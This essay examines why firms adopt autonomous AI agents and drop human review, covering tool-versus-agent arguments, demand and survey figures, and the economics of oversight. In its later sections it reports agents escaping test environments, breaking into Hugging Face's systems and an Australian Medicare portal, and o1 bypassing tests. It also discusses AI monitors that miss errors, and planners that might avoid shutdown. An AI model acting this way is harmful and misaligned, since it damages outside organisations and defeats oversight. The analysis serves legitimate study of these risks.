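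Keeping a person in the loop may eventually make the results worse. Branwen describes this happening in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the players were mostly picking from moves the computer suggested. From around 2007, he says, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, decided more and more of the games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. In work without those, a person may know things about the purpose of the job that the machine doesn't.

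Branwen accepts that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. All of this pressure is toward operational autonomy, because a firm that stops approving each step only wants its task done sooner.

### Learning by choosing what to learn from

Branwen also argues that agents will be better than tools even at the tasks tools are built for, such as prediction and classification, because a system learns more from data and computation it chooses itself.

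A machine that chooses its own tests can need far fewer examples than one that receives them at random. Suppose a machine has to learn the temperature above which a chemical spoils, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it receives examples at random temperatures, each labeled as spoiled or not, it needs on the order of 1,000 of them before two are likely to fall close enough on either side of the boundary. If it chooses each temperature itself, it can start in the middle. If the chemical spoils there, the boundary must be lower, so the machine next tests the middle of the lower half, and so on. Each test halves the range, so ten are enough. In general, for a precision of ε, choosing the tests reduces the number of examples from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

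Real problems seldom divide so neatly, but Branwen finds the same advantage throughout machine learning. Some systems focus on the most informative parts of an image or sentence, or spend longer on the hard parts of a problem. Others choose which examples to train on, or help design their successors. One of his examples is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it a tool. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself and discovering positions that never appeared in those records.

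He also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing but answer questions, so it can do anything a tool can do, and sometimes more. The proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. He concedes that agents are harder to build, can need far more computing power to train and may sometimes need more data.

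Branwen uses "action" broadly enough to include a program's choice of which part of a photograph to examine, which nobody would want to approve. Modern chatbots make such choices constantly and still leave every action in the outside world to their users. Much of this evidence therefore supports letting a program direct its own computation, which is compatible with being a tool in Karnofsky's sense. The argument is stronger when the machine has to get useful information from outside, such as by running an experiment or trying out a program. Even then it needs only operational autonomy, because choosing an informative test is a way of reaching a goal somebody else set.

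### Wanting the job done and getting a planner

People might also get planning machines without asking for them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares this to a market for tables. If customers want tables, and the cheapest way to make one is from flammable wood, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though customers would happily buy fireproof ones.

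He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that understand what they could do with more power. He gives several reasons why an automated economy might not rely on them. Translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require such planning, specialised systems may need less of it, and the danger might deter developers. He still expects developers to have incentives to build these systems, mainly because they would be useful. Selling a product or running an experiment involves predicting the results of different actions and choosing one, so a machine that can't do this would be of limited use.

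Training methods might also favour systems that plan. Many valuable tasks have little training data, so the most efficient approach may be to train one system with a broad understanding of the world and then adapt it to each task. A system trained only to predict text might also start to make plans internally because planning helps it predict. Carlsmith warns that the developer might not be able to tell whether this has happened.

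He is cautious about this, partly because people have a poor record of guessing which abilities a task requires. He notes that the self-driving cars of 2021 managed with very little understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require a broad understanding. He says he would be substantially reassured to learn that planners weren't uniquely useful.

Carlsmith also shows how bounded services could add up to an agent. Suppose a company wants to automate its chief executive's strategic planning. One program generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another divides the chosen plan into jobs for further programs. No single program is pursuing the company's earnings, but the combination is. This is awkward for Drexler's proposal, because each component could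 pass its own safety test while the company assembled exactly the sort of machine the tests were meant to avoid. On the other hand, a modular design gives people places to step in, and a human could still do the ethical review. (She would then be the slowest part.)

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) add some less practical motives in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They agree that agents should be cheaper because they need less human labour, and they think agents may also find better solutions because nobody has told them how to proceed. They cite AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to human observers but helped AlphaGo win. Armies may want agents because they fear making decisions more slowly than their rivals. Scientists may want to build agents for the sake of building them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the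 methods behind modern AI, said in 2015 that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", even though he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called the creation of beings far more intelligent than people a great and glorious goal.

Most buyers would be content with operational autonomy, but someone who wants to create a new kind of being, as Sutton does, may not see it as a defect if a machine has its own purposes.

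Chan and colleagues call the risk of failure an "unfortunately weak" barrier to building agents, because hype and investment push companies to build them anyway. Deployed AI systems often don't work, and a system that chooses its own methods can fail in more ways. Chan and colleagues also reject the idea that building such systems is inevitable, and note that people can campaign against particular systems while working to make others less harmful.

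### What training on long tasks rewards

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system by rewarding results. For a language model that has to do long tasks on a computer, it works roughly like this:

1. The developer sets a task with a result that a program can check, such as repairing software until it passes its tests.
2. The model attempts the task many times, and each attempt may involve hundreds of actions.
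3. The checker gives each attempt a score.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to act as it did in the high-scoring attempts.

In the simplest version of this training, nobody grades the individual steps. If the successful attempts tended to start with a plan, or to go back and try something else after an error, the model becomes more likely to do those things. If there was nobody to consult during training, stopping to ask a question never raised the score. Developers can add a simulated user or a penalty for risky actions, but they have to anticipate the need for them.

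Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that make a system more agentic: it works out for itself how to reach a goal, affects the world without a human in between, behaves as though it were pursuing a measurable objective, and makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. Training on long tasks directly strengthens all of these except the effect on the world, which depends on whether somebody connects the model to real tools. In their example of a literature review, a search engine leaves the user to type the queries, open the papers and write the summary, while a more agentic system needs only the topic.

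Branwen explains that records of other people's work are a poor substitute for this training. Experts avoid the stupidest mistakes, so their records contain few examples of how to recover from one. Records of random attempts contain hardly any successes to learn from. For example, a robot arm that moved at random would almost never pick anything up. The arm will make progress if it can try its best guess, measure how close it came and try again.

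This training is the most likely source of goal autonomy when a company is just trying to make a useful product. The checker rewards a result, and a model can sometimes get that result in ways nobody intended. The makers of online recommendation systems have faced a version of this problem. Meta, YouTube and Spotify have all used reinforcement learning to choose what to show people, and Chan and colleagues cite research showing that systems with long time horizons have an incentive to change their users' preferences. This can happen even if no one at the company wanted it, because a person who has come to like whatever the system shows her is easier to keep on the site.

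*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. It mentions OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. Both models got past obstacles that would have stopped a mere tool. But they were still working on their assigned tasks, so these cases are better evidence of operational autonomy than of goal autonomy. Goal autonomy would require something more, such as a habit of getting past obstacles that persisted even when the obstacle was the user's instruction to stop. Training that rewards only success could plausibly produce such a habit, but these two incidents don't show whether it does.

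### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to avoid this kind of training. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories that might explain the data, and another would weigh those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system's training would not reward it for pleasing users or causing particular outcomes. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

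Such a system could suggest hypotheses to researchers, but it could also monitor agents. Before each action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and the agent could proceed only if that probability was low enough. In the 200-step task, a check that took one second per step would add just over three minutes, while checks by a person would add 400. If the automated checks were reliable, they would remove much of the time that supervision takes and make it much easier for a firm to let its agents run without human supervision. The most popular use of a non-agentic AI might therefore well be to increase the operational autonomy of other machines.

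Scientist AI cannot finish a job itself, which is a serious drawback if Branwen is right about what customers want. It also cannot learn by trial and error in the world. It could still recommend the most informative experiment, as in the example of the chemical, but somebody else would have to run it. This may hardly matter in a laboratory, where waiting two minutes for human approval is a negligible delay if an experiment takes a week. The delay matters much more in software, where an agent can run a test in seconds.

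A user could easily turn Scientist AI into an agent without changing anything inside it. She would write a short program that describes the situation, asks the system which action is most likely to complete her task, carries out that action, and asks again with the result. A tool asked for the best plan to reach a goal might also recommend that its owner run it as an agent, even if it had no wish to become one. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan makes good use of all the available resources, including the AI itself.

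The wrapped system would get its goal from the user, so it would have operational autonomy but, at least at first, very little goal autonomy. That might make it safer than an agent that has formed habits over years of being rewarded for success, though a good enough planner could still recommend acquiring money or avoiding shutdown, for the reasons Omohundro gave. The developer could add a check that refuses harmful plans and keep the model on its own computers so that nobody else can remove the check. It would be much harder to stop users from wrapping the model, because a programmer might ask the same question as the loop, such as which line of code to change next.

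## What buyers, workers and the public choose

A short program can turn a capable adviser into an agent, but that matters little if hardly anyone wants one. Sales figures, usage records and surveys give some idea of who does, though they measure different things. Demand for AI is weak evidence of demand for agents, because someone who pays for a chatbot may have no interest in them. Demand for agents is also weak evidence that people want them to work unattended, since a buyer may still watch everything an agent does.

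### What companies pay for

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported run-rate revenue of about $81 billion as of 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate scales a recent period's revenue up to a full year, so Anthropic hasn't earned that much. It took in $16.8 billion from July to September, more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. The same article puts OpenAI's run rate near $50 billion, but Axios, relying on unnamed sources, had reported nearly $70 billion in September, so OpenAI's figure is uncertain. Anthropic warned in its filing that its growth could slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (2026).

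These totals combine chatbots and agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of what the agents do. In a sample of nearly a million actions that Claude took for business customers and other developers, software engineering accounted for almost half, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. But the sample counts actions rather than money, and coding is overrepresented because coding jobs involve so many small actions.

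Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity. These commitments show how much it expects to sell and give it a reason to encourage heavy use. An agent that works all night uses far more computing than a chatbot that answers a question.

Ramp, which issues corporate cards, found that the top 1% of businesses supply the vast majority of AI developers' enterprise revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*. In the same article, Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says that most enterprise customers don't use the most advanced models. PYMNTS reports Ramp's finding second-hand, and Mikhailov's claim is an impression from someone in the trade. Even if both are right, the incentive to build agents could be strong, because developers need revenue and the number of customers it comes from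 matters less. But the incentive would be more fragile, since a few large customers could weaken it considerably by changing their minds.

Anthropic also uses its own agents heavily. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that, at the prices customers pay, the company's own use of Claude has been worth more than its monthly personnel costs since April 2026. This comparison overstates the usage relative to personnel costs, because it leaves out stock-based pay and values the usage at customer prices rather than at what it costs to provide. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, while engineers spent more of their time directing and reviewing. The company therefore has its own reason to build better agents, whatever customers want, although it needs their money to pay for the computing.

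### More agents, but no sign yet of more profit

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people online between 4 May and 8 June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

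McKinsey defined an agent as a system that can autonomously plan and carry out several steps of a workflow, but a firm whose staff approve every step could still have said it was scaling agents. An organisation also counted if it was scaling them in at least one part of its business. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, the highest figure for any business function, and 3% in manufacturing. Far more respondents, 47%, said their organisations were scaling chatbots.

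Only 37% of respondents said that AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025, and only 6% attributed both a significant benefit and at least 5% of profit to it. These figures don't establish that firms have no need for agents, because the question covered all AI, not agents in particular. The share of firms that benefit could also stay flat while those firms benefit more. The answers were respondents' own impressions, which nobody checked against company accounts, and many respondents were bosses. Of the 1,490 who described their own experience of using AI at work, 654 were top executives and only 195 had no managerial role.

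Whatever the profits, 60% of respondents expected their organisations to spend more on AI over the next year. Some may expect the returns to arrive later, and some may fear falling behind. A fifth said running costs had already limited their use of AI. The clearest sign of a practical benefit is that 32% said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one piece of software because it could build its own with coding agents.

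AI has replaced fewer people than managers expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents predicted that AI would shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had.

### How long people leave an agent alone

Anthropic's usage records come closest to measuring demand for unattended work. A "turn" in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

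Users also supervised differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic takes this to mean that people stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. That is plausible, but the agent asks for approval of every action unless its user changes the setting, so some of these people may have changed it because they never liked approving each action. People who didn't trust the agent may also have given up long before their 750th session, which would leave only more trusting users in the experienced group.

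People supervised complex work less. When customers' own programs requested actions from Claude, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps to approve. Across all tasks, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't see whether customers reviewed the results later or whether some of the riskier actions were only tests. The data also predate several newer models, so the longest turns may well be longer now. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but that figure doesn't measure how long they let it work unsupervised.

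Anthropic argues that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, though it admits that the comparison is loose. A simpler explanation for users' caution is that METR's estimate allows for the agent failing half the time, which gives a programmer good reason to keep checking on it. Anthropic's own staff stepped in less as results improved. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

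### Too much code to read

A firm can end up supervising its AI agents less without intending to. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer proposes to add to a program, normally after a colleague has reviewed them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

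The company reached its target after ten months. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate of AI's effect was smaller than that increase, at about 46%. It came from comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

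The reviewers couldn't keep up, because the company's pull requests more than tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also read less carefully, and the share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Late in the study, the company began to let software approve some changes by itself.

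This could happen without anyone at the company wanting unattended agents, because its managers wanted more code and human review was slowing them down. So far the shift doesn't seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality, since developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before. But developers reverse a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault, and this measure misses code that merely becomes harder to maintain. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound on what a typical firm could expect.

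Pull requests aren't finished products, however. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. Using every kind of tool, including agents that work alone until the job is done, raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%. The number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. The gains shrank at almost every stage:

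| Increase in | From autocomplete | From an agent the developer supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. From the autocomplete figures, they estimate that the two are poor substitutes, so a large amount of code is of little use without more people to check and assemble it. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and human effort at the later stages stays the same. With their estimates, the next stage's output is multiplied by (0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3). Doubling the amount of code then raises output by 43% at the next stage and 25% at the one after. An unlimited supply of code would raise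 output at those stages by only 59% and 32%.

Supervised agents beat these predictions in the middle stages, probably because they help with more than writing code. If the model is roughly right, a firm that already has plenty of AI-written code gains little from more of it and much more from reducing the human work that comes afterwards. It therefore has a reason to automate review, whether or not anyone there likes the idea. (Whether that pays depends on what the reviewer would have caught.)

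Other estimates of AI's effect are much lower. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States but raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. They estimated the effect on developers in general, while Demirer and colleagues studied people who had adopted particular tools, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

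The public has shown little interest in the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But Demirer and colleagues found that total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on Apple's app store, Google's or the one for Chrome browser extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings in their first three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

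That could mean the new apps are poor, or that people haven't found them yet. The result also leaves out software that firms build for their own use, which never appears in an app store. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents had chosen to build software this way instead of buying a product. The result is therefore good evidence that agents haven't yet given consumers many new apps they want, but much weaker evidence about businesses.

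### What workers and voters say they want

The people who use an agent at work often aren't the people who buy it. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 American workers whether they wanted agents to do their tasks, covering 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Before answering, workers considered job loss and how much they enjoyed each task. They wanted an agent for about 46% of the tasks, most commonly to free up time for more valuable work.

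The workers also chose how much say they wanted to keep, on a five-level scale from an agent that does the task alone to one that needs a person involved continuously. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common preference in 47 of the occupations. This suggests considerable demand for agents, but much less for ones that work unattended. But the survey took place in early 2025, when few people had worked with an agent, and their preferences may change with experience, as those of Claude Code's users seem to.

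Employers can also ignore these preferences. In McKinsey's survey, 47% of middle managers and non-managerial staff reported at least one bad effect of using AI, such as more stress, mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work. Among executives and senior managers, who are the most likely to decide on a purchase, the figure was 31%.

Polls on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, cover yet another topic. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% thought developers should either wait to build superhuman AI until it was proved safe and controllable, or never build it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

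The 64% includes both people who would never accept superhuman AI and people who would accept it conditionally. The condition is easy to agree with because the question mentions no downside to waiting. A person could give that answer and still use a coding agent without being inconsistent. But the poll shows that many people don't feel a need for the machines that several companies are trying to build. They would have to express this through politics, because refusing to buy doesn't prevent a company from developing such a system with other customers' money.

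### Which claims of "little need" survive

Some buyers want agents, but the evidence suggests that most organisations can manage without them. Even at large firms, most respondents weren't scaling them. Developers still have little reason to stop building agents while a small number of customers pay so much for them.

The claim that people don't want to leave agents unattended fits most current use, where agents work in 45-second turns, but it predicts future use less well. Experienced users approve fewer individual actions, and the software company reduced human review once there was too much code to read.

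It is harder to say whether society needs more agents. Profits and app use have stayed flat, so the benefits so far are smaller than the amount of code would suggest, but neither measure captures everything agents do for people or the burdens they place on others. The view that the total benefit is small is still defensible, but even if it is right, firms may keep buying agents.

These buyers' choices barely weaken Schank's and Dennett's claim that nobody needs a machine with purposes of its own, since none of the buyers was paying for goal autonomy. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer its user a choice between approaches. When users interrupted it, they were most often supplying technical context it lacked or correcting it. Anthropic trains its model to ask when a task is ambiguous, so the stops partly reflect the company's choices, but customers have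 been willing to pay for an agent that asks them what they want.

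## When removing the human pays a firm, and when it pays society

An agent that asks its user what she wants needs a person to answer, and that person's time costs money. A firm deciding whether to keep a human reviewer will compare her pay with the cost of the errors she prevents. The firm's best choice may be bad for everyone else, because some errors harm people outside the firm and because the firm has no stake in what a replaced worker does next.

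### The break-even point

In this example with invented numbers, a company uses an agent to process its invoices, and the agent makes an error in 5% of tasks. A person can review each task for $15. She catches 80% of the errors and corrects them at no further cost. An error that nobody catches costs L dollars.

1. If the agent works unattended, errors cost an average of 0.05 × L per task.
2. If a person reviews the work, a fifth of the errors still get through, so 1% of tasks end in an uncaught error. The company pays $15 + 0.01 × L per task.
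3. Unattended work is cheaper when 0.05 × L is less than $15 + 0.01 × L.
4. Taking 0.01 × L from both sides leaves 0.04 × L < $15, so L must be less than $375.

The threshold is the cost of a review divided by the chance that the review prevents an error. If the agent errs in only 1% of tasks, that chance is 0.01 × 0.8, and the threshold rises to $1,875. A company whose uncaught errors cost $1,000 each would pay for a reviewer with the first agent but not with the second.

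Now suppose the company bears only half of each loss, and its suppliers bear the rest. The company's average loss per task is then 0.025 × L without review and 0.005 × L with it. Unattended work is cheaper for the company when 0.02 × L < $15, so the threshold doubles to $750. If an uncaught error does $600 of damage in total, a $15 review prevents $24 of damage on average, so dropping it leaves the company and its suppliers a combined $9 worse off per task. But the review saves the company only $12, so the company drops the reviewer.

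Rare disasters widen the gap between what pays a firm and what pays society. Suppose that out of every 100 uncaught errors, 99 cost $100 each and one costs $100,000. The average cost is $1,099, well above the $375 at which review becomes worth paying for. But a small company that would go bankrupt after losing $10,000 faces an average cost of only $199, too little to justify review, because others bear the rest of the loss. The company is also unlikely to learn about the risk from experience. At a 5% error rate, the disaster happens about once in 2,000 tasks, so a company that has run the agent 500 times has probably never seen one.

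### Why a better agent is harder to check

The calculation favours review by holding its price and quality fixed as the agent improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses almost the same arrangement, in which the final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the human reviewer fails to notice. How often she notices depends on her effort. It proves that if her pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping her attentive grows without limit as the AI improves.

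Suppose that reading a task carefully takes effort she values at $10, and the company pays her a bonus whenever the result is correct. With the 5% agent, her care raises the chance of a correct result from 95% to 99%, so the bonus must be at least $10 ÷ 0.04, or $250, to make the effort worthwhile. With the 1% agent, her care raises the chance from 99% to 99.8%, so the bonus must be at least $1,250. The company would owe this bonus on nearly every task, including those she never read. Planting a few errors and rewarding her for finding them would be much cheaper.

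She may also lose the skill to step in. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a result it credits to Singh and colleagues. People keep their skill by diagnosing the AI's failures and lose it when they don't practise, so a more reliable AI gives them less to learn from. The share of cases they must work on to stay competent is γ ÷ (φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast diagnosing failures builds skill, and γ is how fast skill fades. If γ is a twentieth of φ, people have to work on half the cases when the AI fails 5% of the time, and on 83% when it fails 1% of the time. The formula assumes a particular way of learning, so these percentages mean little, but it is plausible that people must work on a larger share of cases as the AI becomes more reliable.

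If an agent errs on 5% of tasks and a reviewer catches only 20% of those errors, paying her $15 per task is worthwhile only when an uncaught error costs at least $1,500, so poor review gives a firm a good reason to drop review altogether.

### How errors compound

An agent is much less likely to complete a task with many steps than to get any one step right. If it gets each step right with probability r, and a single error ruins the job, it completes n steps with probability r^n. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 200 steps is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

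| Reliability of each step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 13% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

If an agent's error rate per step falls tenfold, it can do a job about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% can turn an agent that nearly always fails at a long job into one that usually succeeds.

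The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that notice their own mistakes. If the agent fixes 80% of its mistakes before they do damage, its effective reliability is 99.8% per step, and it completes 67% of 200-step jobs. The formula overestimates the success rate if one mistake makes the next more likely, as can happen when the agent builds on a false result.

Long jobs also change the break-even point. When an agent fails at 87% of its jobs, a reviewer has many failures to catch, so even at $150 to read a whole job, review pays for itself once an uncaught failure costs more than about $217. A firm should therefore be quicker to trust an agent with a thousand short tasks than with one very long one, unless almost nobody can check the long one at a reasonable price.

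### When checking costs more than doing

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy around that exception. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the work depends on people, and the paper models it as an expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the work is right and divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, but an investor in a new company may wait years to find out whether she was right.

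They use this to explain why chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code caught on first, since a person can judge the output in seconds. They worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Experience makes an expert faster, but it also raises her wage, so each review may cost more. If only a specialist who charges $300 can review the 5% agent's work, the threshold rises from $375 to $7,500. A firm may therefore check an agent's work closely on invoices but not on a complicated contract.

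Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use a second AI to check the first, and warn that two similar models may share the same blind spots. Suppose a firm believes its AI checker catches 80% of the agent's errors, leaving an error rate of 1%. It will then pay for a human reviewer only if an uncaught error costs more than $1,875. If the checker actually catches only 20%, the remaining error rate is 4%, and a human is worth paying for when an uncaught error costs more than about $469. The cheap checker still helps a little, but when an error costs between those two amounts, the firm's overconfidence leads it to go without a reviewer it needs.

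The harm can stay hidden for a long time. One of their examples is a tutoring program that raises students' satisfaction by giving them answers instead of making them struggle. Another is a fund that earns steady returns by taking a risk that nobody can see until it ruins the fund. They have no data on the main quantities in their theory, including the penalty for shared blind spots, so they can't establish how common such cases are. They think investing in verification could prevent the worst outcomes.

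### Liability, insurance and security

Liability makes firms pay for harm to outsiders, but only if somebody can connect the harm to a firm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI tells him that a defence contractor's network has been used from his house. Every company says that its agents followed instructions, and some of the agents no longer exist. A court can't decide whether the man or a developer should pay until someone works out which agent did what, and on whose behalf.

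*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) adds that the usual ways of keeping employees honest, such as watching them or threatening to fire them, may not work on agents. Agents make decisions that nobody can fully interpret, at a speed and scale nobody can follow. If victims seldom identify the responsible firm, the firm's expected share of each loss could be far below one half. If that share were a tenth, the $375 threshold would become $3,750.

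An insurer could restore some of the missing incentive to keep human reviewers by charging firms more when they drop them. But some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies, and Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI at the start of 2026. A wealthy firm without cover may keep its reviewers because it has to bear its own losses, but a firm with few assets can run the agent anyway and leave its victims uncompensated.

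Security risks weigh against autonomy too. An agent needs access to files, accounts or money to do much unattended, and anyone who misleads the agent can misuse that access. The firm can restrict the agent's access, but the agent will then stop more often to ask for help. Agents can also endanger other people's security.

### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR later reported that about 700 agents had taken part. Hugging Face had done nothing to invite the break-in but had to respond to it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and a full record of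 what the agents did. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither as of 27 July.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group accused the company of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" and of diverting work and resources into dealing with the breach. The group asked for a court order against further unauthorised access. Such an order could make OpenAI's testing more expensive without repaying Hugging Face. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that California bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own, but that OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

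Another OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website on 19 June. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved unpublished data, which ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes as aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

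OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Government security staff saw the email the next day and worked for several days and at least one night to confirm the weakness and secure the portal. The government then set up a taskforce and a review. Taxpayers fund the security staff, the taskforce and the review. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

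In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

All of these agents were working for their developers, so the breaches can't be used to estimate how often the agents that customers use go wrong. They do show that outsiders can end up cleaning up without pay. OpenAI faced a lawsuit and a furious government, and it paused some of its work afterwards, but these consequences bear little relation to what its victims spent.

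Having a human review every run would have been far too expensive a way to prevent this. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of problematic behaviour by agents. If a developer had that many bad runs among several billion, the rate would be roughly one in 100,000. At that rate, a $15 review that catches 80% of bad runs would pay for itself only if a bad run cost at least about $1.9 million on average. Many of the possible cases were probably harmless, so a developer would do better to build stronger barriers around its tests. How much it spends on them still depends on how much of the damage it expects to pay for.

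### Replacing a worker for almost no gain

Even an agent that never makes a mistake can do society more harm than good. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers without raising productivity much. Their examples include self-checkout machines and automated customer service.

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and her employer pays another $4,000 in payroll tax, so she costs $54,000. An agent can do the same work. Because the old job still gets done, society's gain is the value of whatever she does next, minus the cost of the agent.

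| | Agent costing $10,000 | Agent costing $53,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's saving per year | $44,000 | $1,000 |
| Society's gain if she moves at once to work worth $54,000 | $44,000 | $1,000 |
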